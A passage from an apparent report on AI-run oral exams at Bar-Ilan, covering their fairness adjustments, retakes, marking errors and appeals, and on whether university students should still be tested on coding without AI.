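Some of Bar-Ilan's arrangements are worth copying. Students could take the exam in Hebrew or English. The clock stopped while they waited for the AI's next question, and those entitled to extra time got it automatically. If a student wrote that they were panicking or couldn't continue, the AI would end the exam without a grade so that staff could arrange another. This never happened in 546 exams. Typed exams may be fairly calm, but some anxious students may not have told the AI how they felt.

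Typing may help a student with a stammer or a hearing impairment, but make the exam harder for one with dyslexia or a hand injury. Bar-Ilan's extra-time allowance was three minutes on top of 16, or 19%, whereas British universities commonly allow 25%. Students ran out of time in 47 of the 461 exams that Sarne and colleagues analysed, and were still typing in 45 of those 47.

British law requires universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, but they don't have to lower the standard of competence. The examiner therefore has to decide which skills the course is meant to test. Data analysis courses are rarely meant to test how quickly students speak, so a student could answer the same questions in writing, in a quiet room, with more time. If the course is testing whether students can find a fault without AI, the adjustment shouldn't include a chatbot that finds it for them.

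When Bar-Ilan students retook an exam, the median change was a rise of 11 points. Students usually asked for a retake after a disappointing score, so some of the rise was probably due to bad luck the first time, and some may have been due to learning. Either way, 11 more points on the unaided part would take the student in the example from 63 to about 70. Because a second attempt can make such a large difference, all students should have the same chance of one, including those who are too shy to ask.

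In 148 of 216 code reviews for the third exercise, Bar-Ilan's AI deducted marks for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. Only 13 appeals concerned this error, but the university corrected the marks of every affected student. Across the course, staff upheld 16 of the 23 appeals at least in part, including all five that challenged the oral exam. A Cambridge team that uses AI to examine students should have a person check a random sample of marks rather than rely on appeals to find mistakes.

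Students who can't afford the best AI tools are at a disadvantage mainly in coursework. If a paid model improves a data analysis by 10 marks, it adds 4 to the final mark when coursework counts for 40%, or 2.5 at Bar-Ilan, where it counts for 25%. Supervised assessment prevents students from using the tool, but those who had a better AI tutor at home may still have learned more.

A university can give everyone the same model and the same usage limit for the assignment. This won't stop a student from using a better model privately, but nobody will have to pay to complete the work. The university should also give students time to practise, since some will have used these tools for years. Imperial provides no formal AI training on its module because it thinks the students don't need any. This may be true of Master's students in computational science, but probably not of every second-year economics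 student.

### Should students still have to code without AI?

Maier and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to use them. An exam without these tools may therefore test students in conditions they will rarely meet again. Memorising syntax also takes time that students could spend on subjects such as economics or genetics.

AI also lets people do analyses they couldn't otherwise attempt. The *Cambridge AI in Teaching Forum* includes a talk on a third-year geography course whose students don't need a background in maths or coding. Their teachers encourage them to use AI to troubleshoot code for analysing environmental data. A strict test of unaided coding might exclude some of these students from work they can do well with help.

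The main argument for unaided tests is that people need to understand code to notice when AI gets it wrong. Choudhuri's *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 45% described using AI to do familiar work faster, and 37% to do work that had previously been beyond them. But Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge that work themselves. Those using AI for work that was previously beyond them may be the least able to do this.

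Unaided tests can also distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. For most of them, stronger signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower growth in skill. But among recent users who reached the ICPC, an international university contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards AI was associated with better contest results. AI may therefore help people who use it to practise more and hold back those who use it to practise less. The study can't prove this, because people who reach the ICPC are already exceptional.

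Much of the disagreement depends on whether students can learn to judge code without writing much of it. They could skip much of the writing if reading and questioning AI's code teaches judgement as effectively as writing code does, but not if judgement comes mostly from fixing their own errors. Shen and Tamkin's results don't settle this, because although the people who had AI write the code and then asked about it got the highest scores, there were only two of them.

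A Cambridge team could test this by having half its students practise by writing short analyses and the other half by repairing AI-written ones, for the same number of hours. Without using AI, both groups would then look for faults in an unfamiliar analysis.

Until someone runs a trial like this, economics and genomic medicine courses should probably keep a short unaided test, but mainly ask students to read code, find faults and make small changes. Writing a whole program from scratch matters more for students who will build software. AI will also get better at finding faults, and a current model might well detect the wages of −99 if asked to check. But the student would still have to decide whether people who left the training scheme after a week count as having taken part, and defend that choice to whoever is paying for the scheme.
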